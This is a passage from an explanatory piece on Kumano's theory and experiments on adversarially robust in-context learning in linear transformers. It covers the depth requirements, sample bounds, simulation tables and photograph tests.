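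In an example with two features, the means are 1 and 0.1, the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the attack budget is 0.3. The features are equally informative, since each has a mean equal to its standard deviation. The standard weights are (1, 10), so each feature contributes 1 to the average margin. But the attacker can push the second feature from 0.1 to −0.2, and the weight of 10 multiplies that change. The full attack removes $0.3 \times \sqrt{101} \approx 3$ from an average margin of 2. For the robust classifier, $\tau$ is about 0.4, which gives weights of about (0.71, 0.24).

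| Weights | Average margin | Under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, (1, 10) | 2 | −1.01 | 92% | 24% |
| Robust, (0.71, 0.24) | 0.74 | 0.51 | 85% | 76% |

The second feature is fragile in Goh's sense, because it relies on a direction in which the inputs hardly differ. The robust classifier still uses it, but with a much smaller weight, which lowers its clean accuracy by seven points.

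### How many layers, tasks and examples

A transformer has to produce these weights from clean examples alone. In Kumano's construction, one layer can only produce weights proportional to $\mu$. Each further layer allows one more multiplication by $\Sigma$, so a model with $L$ layers can combine

$$\mu,\ \Sigma\mu,\ \Sigma^2\mu,\ \dots,\ \Sigma^{L-1}\mu.$$

Let $r$ be the number of different variances among the independent features whose mean isn't zero. The robust weights are a combination of the first $r$ of these terms, and the theorem requires $L \ge r$.

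In the two-feature case, $r = 2$, $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and $\Sigma\mu = (1, 0.001)$. Two layers can reach the robust weights, because $2.456\,\mu - 1.742\,\Sigma\mu \approx (0.714, 0.244)$. One layer cannot reach them, but its weights of (1, 0.1) would give a robust accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 76.3% for the best weights. Meeting the depth condition guarantees the optimum, but a shallower model may still come very close, as a two-layer model did in a simulation with $r = 10$.

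Suppose the developer trains on $T$ tasks with attacked queries and $N$ clean examples per task. On a new task with $N$ examples, Kumano proves that the model's error rate under attack exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N},$$

with high probability. The first term reflects what the model learns across tasks, and the second reflects what it learns from the examples of the new one. To make the first term ten times smaller, the developer needs 100 times as many training tasks. The second needs only ten times as many examples. A user can't make up for too few training tasks by supplying more examples, at least according to this bound.

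The theorem assumes that the attacker can't cancel the whole class signal ($\varepsilon < \|\mu\|_2$) and that training finds the best parameters for its tasks, which ordinary optimisation may not do. Kumano proves that gradient-based training finds these parameters in a much narrower case, with two layers, $r \le 2$ and only one trainable matrix.

When the budget is positive and $r \ge 2$, standard training does not reach the optimal robust accuracy even with unlimited tasks and examples, because it converges to the weights $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, which are best for clean queries. In the two-feature case, its robust accuracy would stay at 24%, although 76% is possible. When $r = 1$, dividing by the variances scales all the weights by the same factor, so the standard and robust classifiers are the same and the gap disappears. The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also disappears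 when $r = 1$, but no amount of data removes it when $r \ge 2$.

Kumano checked the theory on simulated tasks with 100 features, ten of which carried information. The table gives results for ten-layer linear transformers trained on 1,000 tasks. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Examples per task | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6%, 63.5% | 84.8%, 67.8% |
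| 50 | 95.1%, 52.8% | 92.4%, 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0%, 45.1% | 93.6%, 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4%, 45.1% | 94.0%, 77.6% |

With more examples, the ordinary model became more accurate on clean queries but less robust, presumably because it got better at using the fragile features. Its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 21 points across the five training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. The adversarially trained model improved on both measures.

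Robustness also takes more examples. Kumano considers tasks in which the attack can cancel most of the class signal and asks how many examples a model needs to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error. For clean queries, one is enough when $d$ is large. For attacked queries, the number grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, much as Schmidt and colleagues found for learners trained from scratch. Pretraining on many tasks does not remove the need for more examples, because each task has a new rotation that the model can infer only from its examples.

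### Tests on photographs

For photographs, Kumano used six-layer transformers with standard attention. In each task, the transformer received 50 clean examples of each of two classes and had to tell the classes apart. The test classes did not appear in pretraining. Principal component analysis first reduced each picture to 512 numbers that capture the main ways the training images differ.

The attack altered those numbers for the query, not its pixels. The attack's L2 budget was about 2.26, which would change each pixel value by about five brightness levels if spread evenly over a 64-by-64 colour image. The test combined only two of AutoAttack's four attacks because the other two did not suit a model that returns a single score and receives no image grid.

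| Dataset | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy by almost 39 points and lowered clean accuracy by about three. The result on Tiny ImageNet is less impressive, because the robust accuracy of 52.8% is hardly better than a model would get by always giving the same answer, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

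Fifty examples per class is also ten times as many as in a 5-shot task, and the theory gives reason to expect lower robust accuracy with fewer examples. The models were small, and their input came from a fixed linear summary of the pixels instead of a trained feature extractor. This probably explains why even the standard models misclassified more than a fifth of clean photographs in a two-class task.
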